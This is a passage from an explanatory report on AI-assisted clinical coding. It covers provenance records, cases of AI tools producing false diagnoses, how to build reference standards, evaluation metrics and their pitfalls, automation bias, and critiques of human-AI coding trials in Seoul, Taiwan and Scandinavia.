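Good average calibration can also hide bad calibration for rare diseases. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on medical models that read both images and text, cites evidence that withholding answers can then do harm for conditions with few examples. A hospital should therefore check calibration separately for rare diagnoses, or send them all to a person if it has too few to test.

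Agreement between different methods is another possible signal, and the study of IT tickets also used it. For diagnoses, the software could compare a dictionary lookup with a language model's choice and withhold the code if they differ. Agreement between two runs of the same model is weaker evidence, since both may contain the same mistake.

### What to store with each code

Someone who questions a code later needs to know where it came from. For "heart attack in 2015", the stored entry could look like this:

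| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Source text | "heart attack in 2015" |
| Position | Note 4417, characters 212 to 231 |
| Code and official name | 1755008, Old myocardial infarction |
| Context | Present in the patient, past |
| Vocabulary version | SNOMED CT US edition, September 2026 |
| Software version | Mapping program 3.2, with the exact language model, instructions and search index |
| Method and checks | Chosen by the model from ten candidates; passed all checks |
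| Reviewer | Staff number, date and any change made |

The position lets a reviewer see the words around the mention, such as "no evidence of". The vocabulary version shows which entries to revisit when SNOMED CT retires a concept. If a release of the mapping program turns out to be faulty, the hospital can find every code that release produced.

The doctor's wording needs its own field, because HL7 reserves the field beside a SNOMED CT code for officially published terms. Park and colleagues also keep the model's raw output, which helps show whether an error came from the model or a later step.

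The reviewer's entry should show whether the reviewer read the note or only clicked "accept", if the software can detect this.

### A valid code for a false diagnosis

In 2025, a healthy man in his mid-twenties in London was invited to a diabetic eye screening, although he did not have diabetes. A nurse questioned the diagnosis at a routine blood test the next day, and the two of them looked through his notes. *Fortune* reviewed his records and reported the case in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025).

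The diabetes diagnosis came from a summary labelled "generated by Annie AI", a tool from the company Anima Health that suggests summaries and codes to general practices. The summary listed type 2 diabetes, drugs with their doses, and chest pain likely due to angina. It gave the hospital as "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City". The patient had actually been to hospital around that time with severe tonsillitis.

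An NHS representative called it a one-off human error. A staff member had noticed the mistake and begun to correct the summary, but was distracted and saved the original version. The address looks like it came from a sample document, but Anima did not answer Nolan's questions, so the source of the false details is unclear. Nolan presumes, without proof, that the summary led to the invitation.

A code for type 2 diabetes would have passed nearly every check in this sequence. It is a real, current code for a permitted diagnosis, and a man in his twenties can have the disease. It would also have matched the text if the software compared it with the AI's summary. Comparing it with the hospital's letter about the tonsillitis should have shown no support for it. A rule that checked for a blood sugar result before accepting a new diabetes diagnosis might also have flagged the code.

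A more recent English case involved an AI scribe, a tool that drafts notes from a recorded consultation. A test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage seen in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told they had the damage, according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. The case comes from Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, which began its research after patients reported errors in their records.

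Software that checks for negation would not have helped if it read only the scribe's note, because the negating word was already missing. The check has to use the earliest text available, which here is the test result, and a hospital that keeps only the AI's version cannot do this.

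## Measuring how often the mapping is right

Automatic checks catch invented and retired codes, but they cannot show how many of the remaining codes are wrong. To measure this, a hospital needs people to code a sample of notes as a reference standard. Mermel (2021), in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, quotes a definition of a reference standard as simply the best available method. That method can still be wrong, in which case software that codes a note correctly is marked as wrong.

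### Building a reference standard

The test notes should be a random sample of the notes the software will have to code. If a hospital checks only patients who already have a diabetes code, it can learn how many of those codes are wrong, but not how many patients with diabetes have no code. Developers also need to keep the test notes separate from the ones they use to adjust the software. *Extracting Cardiorespiratory Symptoms From Clinical Notes Using Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Bai, Cui and Finkelstein, 2026) used 93 notes to develop its prompts and another 500 to test them.

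The number of codes to check depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a simple percentage, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of codes that are right and n is the number checked. If 80% of 100 codes are right, the margin is about 8 percentage points either way. It falls to 4 points with 400 codes and 2 points with 1,600.

The true margin of error is wider if many of the codes come from the same few notes, because software that misreads one doctor's abbreviation will misread it every time. *SynCABEL* (Remaki, Gérardin and colleagues, 2026), a study of software that links mentions to concepts, allowed for this by resampling whole documents to calculate its margins.

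A random sample will contain few rare diseases. The hospital can add notes on rare diseases, but it should report their results separately or give them less weight in the overall score.

At least two people should code the notes without seeing each other's answers. Trained coders often disagree, and a standard written by one person would include that person's habits. Simple agreement can be misleading when most answers are "no", so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

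kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers agree on 90% of the answers and would have agreed on 80% by chance, kappa is 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5. The nurse and the clinical informatician who labelled the notes for Bai and colleagues had a kappa of 0.75.

More reviewers make the standard more reliable. In *A reliability study for evaluating information extraction from radiology reports* (Hripcsak, Kuperman and colleagues, 1999), 24 doctors read chest X-ray reports and judged whether certain conditions were present. One reliable doctor was enough to measure a system's overall performance, but judging it case by case would take about six doctors. Mapping may need more, because choosing among thousands of codes is harder than answering yes or no.

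When the reviewers disagree, another person or a panel decides. If a diagnosis has several acceptable codes, the standard should list them all. Researchers should also report how often the reviewers agreed before any disagreements were resolved. MDACE, the set of recoded hospital notes that Chen and colleagues used to test KREL, has an agreement of 0.96 to 0.97 on a measure similar to kappa. According to *Code Like Humans* (2025), that is the agreement after disagreements were resolved, so it does not show how often the coders first chose the same code.

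Reviewers should not see the software's codes before they choose their own. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 online workers label themes in community conversations, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. GPT-4's F1 was 0.47 when its output was scored against the labels of people who had seen no suggestions, but 0.79 when the same output was scored against the labels of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. The suggestions did not save time. These workers were not clinical coders and the themes were open to interpretation, so the effect on diagnosis codes may be smaller.

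The person who settles disagreements should not know which answer came from the software. The hospital can put all the answers in the same format, shuffle them and remove labels. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, three adjudicators judged doctors' diagnoses without information that could reveal whether the doctor had seen the AI's suggestions.

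### Why billing codes are a weak standard

Expert coding is expensive. In *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding*, Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020) estimated that two coders would need about 115 weeks to recode the 52,726 admissions in MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston database that many coding studies use. This would cost about $316,000 and still leave disagreements to settle. Most researchers therefore use the codes that the hospital assigned at the time. The newer MIMIC-IV has 122,304 documents with ICD-10 codes, according to *Beyond ICD Codes* (2026).

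Many of these codes have no support in the available text, because the hospital's coders worked from the full chart and the public version of MIMIC-IV leaves out some of those documents (*From Documents to Spans*, 2026). Scoring against these codes therefore lowers a model's recall when it rightly leaves out an unsupported code, and gives it credit when it guesses the code from the hospital's habits.

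The hospital's coders also seem to have missed diagnoses that doctors had written down. Searle and colleagues ran MedCAT, a program that links text to medical concepts, on the lists of discharge diagnoses found in 92% of MIMIC-III's discharge summaries. They looked for the 400 most frequent codes and compared the results with the hospital's codes. For the ten most frequent codes, between 0% and 35% of occurrences appeared to be missing. The code for unspecified high blood pressure was potentially missing 3,312 times, or 16%.

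A qualified coder and a PhD student then checked 1,580 of the codes that MedCAT had found but the hospital had not assigned, and marked 88% as correct. Longer lists of diagnoses tended to have more missing codes, perhaps because coders work to strict time limits and overlook more in complicated cases.

Coders may have been right to leave out some of these codes. MedCAT read only the diagnosis list, and Searle and colleagues suspect that some patients who seemed to lack a code for unspecified septicaemia had a more specific one. Similarly, a coder may have replaced the code for high blood pressure with one that covers both high blood pressure and kidney disease. The 35% is the highest figure for any of the ten codes, so it does not apply to codes overall.

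When codes are missing from hospital records, accurate software scores lower than it should. Suppose a patient has ten diagnoses that should be coded, and the hospital coded eight. Software that finds all ten has a measured precision of 0.8 even though it made no mistakes. Software trained on such records may also learn to leave out the diagnoses that the hospital tends to miss.

Coding accuracy also varies widely between British hospitals. Searle and colleagues cite one review that found a range of 50% to 98%, though the hospitals measured accuracy in different ways.

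One solution is to recode a small number of records carefully. For *MDACE* (2023), professional coders recoded 302 inpatient charts and 52 charts for doctors' fees from MIMIC-III, marking the text that supported each code. The inpatient coders were allowed to stop once they had enough evidence for a code, as coders usually do. They may therefore have left other supporting text unmarked, and a strict comparison would count it as an error if software pointed to that text instead, even if it supported the code equally well.

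Yuan and colleagues had two experts code each of their 207 outpatient notes, with arbitration when they disagreed. A hospital could likewise measure accuracy on a few hundred notes that experts have coded independently, while training its software on the large set of billing codes.

### The Manchester study

*Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding*, by Del-Pinto and colleagues at the University of Manchester, compares how clinicians and software code the same diagnoses. The researchers took 100 random letters from the rheumatology department in Salford. The letters contained 708 lines of diagnoses, which the researchers shuffled so the coders saw each line without the rest of the letter.

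Two rheumatologists divided the lines between them, except for 291 that both coded without knowing which lines were shared. They chose identical codes for 73% of the shared lines (82% of those with one diagnosis, 8% of those with several).

The reference standard came from 130 of the shared lines. A panel of four rheumatologists discussed each line, and when they could not agree, a general physician from outside the hospital decided. Removing 27 lines that were too vague or contained no diagnosis, and one duplicate, left 102.

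The table compares the two clinicians and IMO Concept Tagger, the commercial software, with this standard. The clinicians' figures are averages. A step is one "is a" link in SNOMED CT's hierarchy.

| Lines and coder | Exact match | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lines, clinicians | 78% | 86% | 94% |
| All lines, software | 62% | 76% | 88% |
| One diagnosis, clinicians | 88% | 93% | 98% |
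| One diagnosis, software | 77% | 91% | 96% |
| Several diagnoses, clinicians | 21% | 43% | 75% |
| Several diagnoses, software | 0% | 15% | 55% |

The panel also rated how well each answer captured what the doctor had meant. It rated 98% of the clinicians' answers and 88% of the software's as good or acceptable, and 85% and 75% as good.

With about 100 lines, the software's 62% has a margin of error of roughly 9 points. The results for lines with several diagnoses are much less certain, because lines with one diagnosis were seven times as common.

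The study's design probably favoured the two clinicians. Both were on the panel that wrote the standard, so they helped to rate their own answers, and the panel could see their codes while it wrote. The true gap between clinicians and software may be smaller than 16 points. At least one author was affiliated with IMO, which makes the software, so the company had an interest in the result.

IMO Concept Tagger predates current language models, so its 62% is weak evidence of how well they would do. The clinicians' 78% is more useful today, as a human score to compare newer software with. However, all the lines came from one rheumatology department, and lines from another specialty might be easier or harder to map.

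The panel's ratings also depend on its specialty. When the software mapped "shoulder tendonitis" to "Disorder of tendon of shoulder region", the panel rejected the match as too broad. Del-Pinto and colleagues note that doctors less focused on joints and tendons might have accepted it.

### How close is close enough

For ICD codes, researchers can relax the exact-match test by comparing only the first three characters or by accepting a match one or two levels higher in the hierarchy. When Yuan and colleagues accepted matches one level up, the best model's F1 rose from 43.0% to 49.6%.

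A looser test can hide serious errors. One of Yuan and colleagues' models gave M25.561 (pain in the right knee) for a patient with pain in the left knee (M25.562). The two codes are the same one level up, so a test at that level would count the answer as correct. The error could matter a great deal to a surgeon, though it would not affect a count of patients with knee pain.

Bai and colleagues compared only the first three characters of each code, which missed some errors. In one example they give, a model coded premature ventricular contractions, which are extra heartbeats, as R00.1, the code for an unusually slow heartbeat. The answer counted as correct because the right code also begins with R00.

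For SNOMED CT, researchers instead count the steps between concepts in the hierarchy. When a line has several diagnoses, Del-Pinto and colleagues match each code to the nearest one in the other answer and average the distances. For example, "Left shoulder tendonitis and a fractured clavicle" might be coded as "Shoulder tendinitis" and "Fracture of clavicle" in one answer, and as "Disorder of tendon of shoulder region" and "Fracture of clavicle" in the other. The shoulder codes are two steps apart and the clavicle codes are identical, so the average distance is (2 + 0) ÷ 2 = 1.

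Del-Pinto and colleagues consider distance a good and cheap substitute for a panel's ratings, but their results support this only in part:

| Panel's rating | Exact match | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 86% | 91% | 96% |
| Acceptable | 0% | 43% | 69% |
| Not acceptable | 0% | 20% | 60% |

A short distance is a fairly good sign that an answer is good, but it is much less helpful for telling acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. Of the unacceptable answers, 60% were within three steps of the standard, though this percentage is rough because there were few such answers. For example, the panel rejected "Disorder of colon" for "Mild colitis", although it was only one step from the right concept.

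Some researchers report a top-five hit rate, which counts an answer as right if the correct code is among the first five suggestions. This measure suits software that shows a clinician a short menu, but it overstates the accuracy of software that stores its first suggestion automatically. For the system by Peña Gnecco and colleagues, the top-five rate was ten percentage points higher than the share of mentions with the right concept in first place.

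Precision at N, a related measure for ICD coding, is the share of the first N suggestions that are right. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) lists it among the standard measures. The highest possible score depends on how many codes are right for the patient. If only three codes are right for a hospital stay, a perfect ranking scores only 60% on its first five suggestions.

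### Using a language model as judge

Software can also score lower because the reference standard is wrong or because SNOMED CT has two codes for practically the same thing. Reviewing every mismatch by hand is slow, so Remaki and colleagues had GPT-5.2 do it. They were testing a version of Llama 3 8B that they had trained on labelled text and on sentences written by another language model. They tested it on Spanish case reports in which the mentions were already marked.

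The trained model gave exactly the right SNOMED CT code for 67.0% of the mentions. GPT-5.2 sorted the mismatches into four groups: correct despite the different code, too broad, too narrow, or unrelated. Counting the mismatches it labelled correct raised the score to 72.6%. Of all the answers, 11.0% were too broad, 5.9% were too narrow and 10.5% were unrelated.

A clinician labelled 150 of the mismatches to test the judge, GPT-5.2, which agreed with the clinician on 66.2% of them. When GPT-5.2 rated an answer correct, the clinician agreed 79% of the time. Its ratings were too lenient in 12.4% of cases, which implies that they were too strict in about 21%. Remaki and colleagues therefore regard its ratings as a lower limit on the share of valid answers.

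This is plausible but not certain. Some of the harsh ratings may have been for answers the clinician also considered wrong, such as a code rated unrelated when it was only too broad. Correcting those ratings would not raise the 72.6%.

Bavaresco (2025) recommends testing a model judge against human ratings for each new task. OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-5.2 that may be better judges, but a hospital would still need to test them on its own notes. The hospital should also publish the exact-match score, which does not depend on the choice of judge.

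### How averaging changes the score

Suppose a set of notes contains 90 cases of high blood pressure and 10 of a rare disease, and software finds every case of high blood pressure but none of the rare disease. Recall is 90% if evaluators pool all the cases, but 50% if they calculate it for each disease and average the two. A rare disease clinic would care more about the second figure. *Beyond ICD Codes* uses pooled F1 as its main measure and also reports the average over codes.

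Averaging over notes can cause a different problem, because notes with nothing to find can raise the average. Bai and colleagues asked two open models to find heart and breathing symptoms, such as coughs and palpitations, and give each an ICD-10-CM category from R00 to R09. Only 69 of the 500 test notes contained such a symptom, and a note received a perfect score if neither the experts nor the model found one.

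| How the F1 for codes was calculated | Llama 3.3 70B | gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all 500 notes | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Average over the 69 notes with a symptom | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| All codes pooled | 0.69 | 0.87 |

A program that never assigned a code would be right about the 431 notes without a symptom, so it would score 431 ÷ 500 = 0.86 by the first method, but its pooled F1 would be zero.

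Averaging over the 69 notes avoids this, but it ignores any symptoms the model wrongly reports in the other 431. Pooling includes those errors, which is why Llama's score drops so far. Its pooled precision was 0.59, so about two in five of its codes were wrong, compared with one in ten for gpt-oss-120B. Bai and colleagues added the pooled scores because they recognised that the first method could inflate the results.

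Easy cases can raise a pooled score too, as routine dialysis visits did for CODEXA. The score also depends on how many of the test concepts appeared in the training notes. The model that Remaki and colleagues trained was right for 83.0% of the mentions whose concept appeared in the human-labelled training text, but for only 30.2% of the others. Its overall score of 67.0% would therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy at a hospital with many diagnoses that the training text lacked.

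### What the errors do to patient counts

A small error rate can badly distort a count of patients, because most patients do not have the disease being counted. Suppose that 5% of 10,000 patients have a disease. The software has a sensitivity, or recall, of 88%, which means it codes 88% of the patients who have the disease. Its specificity is 98%, which means it leaves the code out for 98% of the patients who do not.

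| | Have the disease | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded | 440 | 190 | 630 |
| Not coded | 60 | 9,310 | 9,370 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The software is right for 97.5% of patients, but 190 of the 630 it codes as having the disease (30%) do not have it, and it misses 60 patients who do. As a result, the disease appears to affect 6.3% of patients, when the true figure is 5%.

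For rarer diseases, a larger share of the patients on the list are there by mistake. If only 0.5% of the patients had the disease, the software would assign its code to 44 of the 50 who had it and to 199 who did not, so about four in five of the patients on the list would not have the disease.

Improving specificity often helps such a list more than improving sensitivity. In the first example, perfect sensitivity would still leave 190 of 690 people wrongly coded. Raising specificity from 98% to 99.5% would reduce that to about 48 of 488.

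If the hospital knows both error rates, it can correct the total:

true number = (number coded − (1 − specificity) × all patients) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (630 − 0.02 × 10,000) ÷ 0.86 = 500, the right answer. The correction works only if the error rates apply to these patients, so rates measured at another hospital may give the wrong total.

Sensitivity is also hard to measure, because the hospital has to look for the disease in patients without the code. Only 60 of the 9,370 uncoded patients have it, so a random sample of 500 would contain about three. A hospital can find more by sampling extra patients who have another sign of the disease, such as a prescription or an abnormal test result, and then correcting the estimate for the extra sampling.

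The correction can fix a statistic, but someone still has to check the individual codes to find the 190 people who have the wrong diagnosis in their records.

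## Having people review the suggested codes

Recoding every record by hand would find the 190 people with a wrong diagnosis, but it would use up all the time the software saved. A hospital therefore has to decide which codes people will check, and whether reviewers see the software's answer before they form their own. Reviewers who see the software's answer first sometimes accept wrong codes that they would not have chosen themselves.

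### Ways to divide the work

Software can suggest codes while a person is coding. The coder reads the note, sees a short list of codes, and picks from it or searches elsewhere. Such tools are already widely used in the United States, according to *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing from GAO, the office that audits federal programmes for Congress.

The software can also code the whole record first and leave a person to accept, change or delete each code. This is quick when most of the codes are right, but the reviewer has to notice any codes missing from a list that looks complete. Some newer tools can assign codes without a reviewer. GAO cites one developer's figure of more than 95% accuracy at a group of five hospitals, but notes that few independent studies have checked such tools.

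A hospital can instead have a person code the record first and then use software to look for mistakes. *Improving Quality of ICD-10 (International Statistical Classification of Diseases, Tenth Revision) Coding*, the protocol for a Scandinavian trial described below, lists auditing existing codes as one of the two main uses of coding software. Coders who work first can't copy the software's suggestions, but this order probably saves little time.

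Human review takes the least work when people check only the doubtful cases, but this depends on the software identifying those cases. Chen, Hsu and Chen (2026) simulated this approach in *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration*, using the PLM-ICD classifier and 19,827 hospital stays from MIMIC-IV. They assumed that reviewers would correct every error in the stays they checked. Without any review, F1 was 0.593.

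| Stays sent to a reviewer | F1, 10% reviewed | F1, 20% reviewed | F1, 50% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.636 | 0.678 | 0.803 |
| Lowest model confidence | 0.631 | 0.679 | 0.823 |
| Highest estimated financial risk | 0.681 | 0.742 | 0.877 |

Reviewing the fifth of stays with the lowest confidence scores was no better than reviewing a random fifth. The financial score did better, probably in part because it adds up the risk from each code and so favours stays with many codes. Those stays have more errors to correct, but they also take longer to review, so the advantage per hour of work may be smaller than it appears in the table. The simulation ranked whole stays, so a confidence score could still be useful for choosing single codes to withhold.

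Real reviewers miss some errors. When the simulated reviewers failed to correct 30% of the errors they saw, the financial method reduced risk, measured by the money at stake, by 30% instead of 43%. The simulation did not include reviewers who replace a right code with a wrong one.

### When reviewers accept wrong suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation despite evidence against it. The most direct evidence of this bias in clinical coding comes from Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*. They asked 18 people with clinical training, 14 of them medical students, to map mentions in hospital notes to a vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts based largely on SNOMED CT.

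In the first experiment, participants marked a mention, and most then saw ten suggested concepts. For one group, the researchers removed the right concept from a quarter of the less obvious lists. These participants seemed to have learned when the software usually failed, and in those cases they searched for a better concept 82% of the time. They searched only 73% of the time when the researchers had removed a concept the software would normally have found. They coded 53% of these mentions correctly, compared with 76% for the other groups, one of which saw no suggestions. For "echo", some settled for "ultrasonography" when a search would have found "echocardiogram".

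In the second experiment, the software filled in many of the mentions and concepts in advance, and 85% of its concepts were right. The typical participant left 17% of the wrong concepts unchanged. Ten people accepted the concept "persistence", meaning mental perseverance, for a patient with a persistent cough. Warning flags on low-confidence suggestions made no noticeable difference.

Participants varied widely in how many of the wrong concepts they accepted. One accepted 8% and another 58%, although the second had scored above average in the first experiment. If 150 of 1,000 suggestions are wrong, a reviewer who accepts 17% of the wrong ones leaves about 26 errors in the record, and one who accepts 58% leaves 87.

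The suggestions also made people less likely to look for what the software had missed. Participants with suggestions marked 58% of the mentions that the software had not filled in, while those without suggestions marked 74% of the same mentions. In a survey afterwards, all the participants with suggestions said the suggestions had made the remaining mentions easier to mark.

Suggestions also helped people code correctly. Participants accepted over 99% of the fully correct suggestions, whereas people working without suggestions coded only 86% of the same mentions correctly. Overall, people with suggestions found slightly more of the right concepts. The groups were very small, though. No patient's care depended on the answers, so professional coders might well be more careful.

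Experiments in other fields have found larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Among inexperienced readers, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% when the suggestion was correct to 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, it fell from 82% to 46%.

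*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a much lower rate in pathology, where wrong AI advice overturned a correct first judgement 7% of the time. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to worsen their effect on performance. Hospital coders often work to tight deadlines, so a trial without time pressure may understate the problem.

People also make the same mistakes as software when they haven't seen its answer. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors who saw a wrong AI diagnosis gave the same diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Doctors who weren't shown the AI's wrong diagnosis still gave it in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference could be due to chance. Without the doctors who hadn't seen the AI's diagnosis for comparison, all 29 errors would have looked like over-reliance on the AI.

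*Digital Registrar* provides some evidence against a strong effect. Two pathologists extracted details from cancer reports by editing a language model's draft, then repeated 196 cases without the draft. They agreed with each other about as often either way. This evidence is limited because they might have remembered their answers from the first time.

Experience may matter more when the reviewer has to overrule the software. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimising the paradigms of human AI collaborative clinical coding*, asked nine coders at a Chinese hospital to code the same ten records, either by hand or with one of two versions of a coding system. Using the system cut the time per record by 30–40%. With the full version, experienced coders did better than the system alone, but interns did worse. The nine coders were spread over three levels of experience and three ways of working,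 so each result depends on about one person. The interns' result is still a reason for caution in hospitals where inexperienced staff would use such a tool, including those in Scandinavia that leave coding to junior doctors.

### The Seoul study

Lee and colleagues compared people, software and the two together on their 2,261 short clinical texts. Three health information managers mapped every text by hand in September 2024. In February 2025 they mapped the same texts again with a list of 20 candidates from the system, but they could ignore the list and search for themselves. A separate panel wrote the reference standard.

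| Result | System alone | People alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| First concept correct | 70.1% | 83.7% | 86.8% |
| At least one of the first five correct | 87.4% | 86.9% | 90.0% |
| Share of correct concepts in the first five, for texts that need several | 59.6% | 45.3% | 49.5% |
| Total time | 7.2 hours of computing | 59.2 hours | 27.3 hours, including computing |

The system raised the share of correct first concepts by 3.1 percentage points, but the gain varied by person. One improved from 85.2% to 90.7% and another from 82.6% to 83.9%.

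The 86.8% is the share of texts whose first concept was one of the right ones, not the share with complete codes. Half of the texts needed more than one concept. For those texts, people using the system recorded about half of the right concepts. The system's top five suggestions contained more of them, so the mappers left out some right concepts that they were shown near the top of the list.

Total time fell by 53.9%. Staff time alone fell by about two thirds, from 1.57 to 0.53 minutes per text. However, the mappers reported their own times for the manual work, while the software timed the assisted work. Everyone also did the manual round first. Four months is long enough to forget most of 2,261 short texts, but the mappers may have become faster and more accurate through practice. Having half of them start with the system would have helped to separate the effect of practice from the effect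 of the system.

Mappers agreed much less when they used the system. The average overlap, meaning the number of concepts two mappers both chose divided by the number at least one of them chose, was 0.915 by hand and 0.639 with the system. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to the longer list of candidates, which let mappers choose different concepts that were each valid.

Agreement fell from 0.969 to 0.836 on the 1,107 texts for which the panel gave only one correct concept, and from 0.862 to 0.450 on texts with several. Weighted by the number of texts, the single-concept texts account for about a quarter of the overall fall. The explanation above can cover that quarter only if the panel overlooked other valid concepts, which is possible because SNOMED CT has many near-duplicates.

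Part of the remaining fall in agreement may simply reflect how many concepts each mapper recorded. With the system, one mapper recorded 3,723 concepts, and the other two recorded 2,634 and 2,540. If one person codes "ESKD on NIPD" as kidney disease and another codes both the kidney disease and the dialysis, their agreement is only 0.5, even though they agree about the disease. The panel had 4,264 concepts in total, so the mapper who recorded the most was probably being more thorough. That mapper also found the largest share of the right concepts.

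When mapping by hand, the mappers agreed almost perfectly on texts with one correct concept but were right only about 83% of the time, so they must often have chosen the same wrong concept. This may be because they worked at the same hospital with the same guidance.

The fall in agreement is weak evidence against automation bias, because agreement would have risen if the mappers had all copied the top candidate. The mappers took 79% of their concepts from the list and found the other 21% themselves. But Lee and colleagues do not report how often the mappers accepted a wrong candidate that they would have avoided when mapping by hand, and a better average does not rule out many such cases.

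### The Taiwanese trial

The largest of the three studies, *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026), was a 13-week randomised trial during normal work at a hospital in Kaohsiung from October to December 2024. Eleven certified coders joined, but one who was close to retirement did not want to use the AI interface and left. The other ten coded 10,688 discharge summaries.

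Each week, a schedule assigned each coder either to code manually or to work with suggestions from one of three models: BioMistral, PubMedGPT-2 or HAN. Coders knew when they had AI suggestions but not which model produced them. The software recorded how long each summary took.

Coders worked significantly faster with each of the three models than by hand. PubMedGPT-2 saved the most time on average, followed by BioMistral and HAN. The article shows the size of the savings in a chart but doesn't give figures in the text.

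This order does not match the models' accuracy. On the summaries from the trial, BioMistral had an F1 of 0.754 in its basic version and 0.779 in its best one, PubMedGPT-2 had 0.528, and HAN had 0.222. Suggestions as poor as HAN's seem unlikely to have saved much time unless coders accepted too many of them or something else made the coders faster.

The trial's timing is one possible explanation. An even rotation between manual coding and three models would have put about 75% of summaries in the AI groups each month, but the actual share was 37% in October, 80% in November and 91% in December. Most of the manual coding therefore came early, and anything else that sped up the work later in the autumn would have made the AI groups look faster. Dai and colleagues did not adjust for the week, and they advise against attributing the time savings entirely to the AI. A national change of ICD-10-CM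 version also cut the rotation short.

The article concludes that coders kept their accuracy, but its F1 scores are for the models' own suggestions. It does not compare the final codes that coders saved with and without AI, so the trial can't show whether coders accepted more wrong codes. The scores may also be too high, because the reference standard for these summaries appears to be the codes that coders saved, often after seeing suggestions. The experiment by Schroeder and colleagues showed how much this can raise a model's score.

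The researchers also tested the models on older records from a second hospital, in Taitung, without retraining them. The best BioMistral version's F1 score fell from 0.779 to 0.636. Doctors there spread diagnoses over more sections of the summary, and some codes, such as the one for a past COVID-19 infection, had not appeared in the training data.

A reviewer would have considerably more to correct at the second hospital than at the first. At the first, about 19% of the model's codes were wrong and it missed 25% of the right ones. At the second, 32% were wrong and it missed 41%. The trial did not include coders at the second hospital, so nobody knows how many of the extra errors they would have caught.

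The ten coders in the trial rated their satisfaction 1,947 times. Those with less than ten years' experience were less satisfied than their senior colleagues, and Dai and colleagues suggest that junior coders may be unsure how to judge a suggestion. This explanation is speculative with so few coders, but it would fit the result for interns in China.

### The trial in Sweden and Norway

Chomutare and colleagues ran a randomised trial of Easy-ICD, a tool that suggests five to seven ICD-10 codes for each note, with coders working on 20 Swedish discharge summaries. The tool covers only diseases of the digestive system, whose codes begin with K. Of the 17 people who enrolled, 15 provided usable data, giving 300 coded notes.

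Everyone coded ten long notes, averaging 307 words, and then ten short ones, averaging 166. Nine people coded the long notes by hand and the short ones with the tool, and the other six did the opposite.

| Notes | Median time by hand | Median time with the tool | Accuracy by hand | Accuracy with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 270 seconds | 121.5 seconds | 62% | 67% |
| Short | 101.5 seconds | 119 seconds | 60% | 70% |

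Chomutare and colleagues estimated that the tool typically saved 123 seconds on long notes, or 46% of the manual time. On short notes, people using the tool were slightly slower, but the difference was not significant. They conclude that the tool is most useful for long notes.

This conclusion is less certain than it looks, because one group of people coded the long notes by hand and a different group coded them with the tool. The web application assigned people to the two groups alternately, but the groups turned out uneven. Five of the six people who used the tool on long notes were Swedish, while six of the nine who coded them by hand were Norwegian. The notes were in Swedish, which Norwegians can usually read, though probably more slowly than Swedes.

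The group of six was faster on both sets of notes, with the tool on the long ones and without it on the short ones. This group may have been faster at coding in general, and the tool may have saved the same proportion of time on every note. The four medians fit this explanation exactly if the group needed 38% less time than the other and the tool saved 27%, which is much less than 46%. This explanation is unproven, but it fits the times as well as one in which the tool helps only with long notes.

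The gains in accuracy were not significant either. The results are compatible with anything from a loss of 11 percentage points to a gain of 20 for long notes, and from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 26 for short notes. The trial therefore can't rule out that the tool made coding somewhat less accurate. The statistical tests also treated all 300 notes as independent, though each person coded 20 of them.

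Other research does not settle whether such tools improve speed or accuracy. Chomutare and colleagues cite an earlier Taiwanese study in which a tool raised coders' median F1 from 0.83 to 0.92 but saved little or no time.

### What the trials can show about safety

The trials give fairly good evidence that suggestions can save time, though probably less than the headline figures. Given the Seoul study, a large average loss of accuracy is unlikely for short texts, at least when the mappers know SNOMED CT well. The study is weaker evidence about coding a whole hospital stay, where the reviewer also has to read a long record and notice which diagnoses are missing.

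Average accuracy is a poor measure of safety because it counts all errors equally. If suggestions help coders add 30 minor diagnoses they would have overlooked, but also lead them to record diabetes in 10 patients who don't have it, accuracy still improves. None of the three trials sorted errors by how much harm they could do, or followed patients to see whether a wrong code affected their care.

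Serious errors are also rare, so measuring a change in their rate takes a large trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% in seriously wrong codes, researchers would need about 2,300 codes in each group, and more if a few coders produced most of them. The Scandinavian trial had 150 notes in each group. The Taiwanese trial was big enough and could have measured safety if independent experts had recoded a random sample of the summaries without knowing which ones involved AI.

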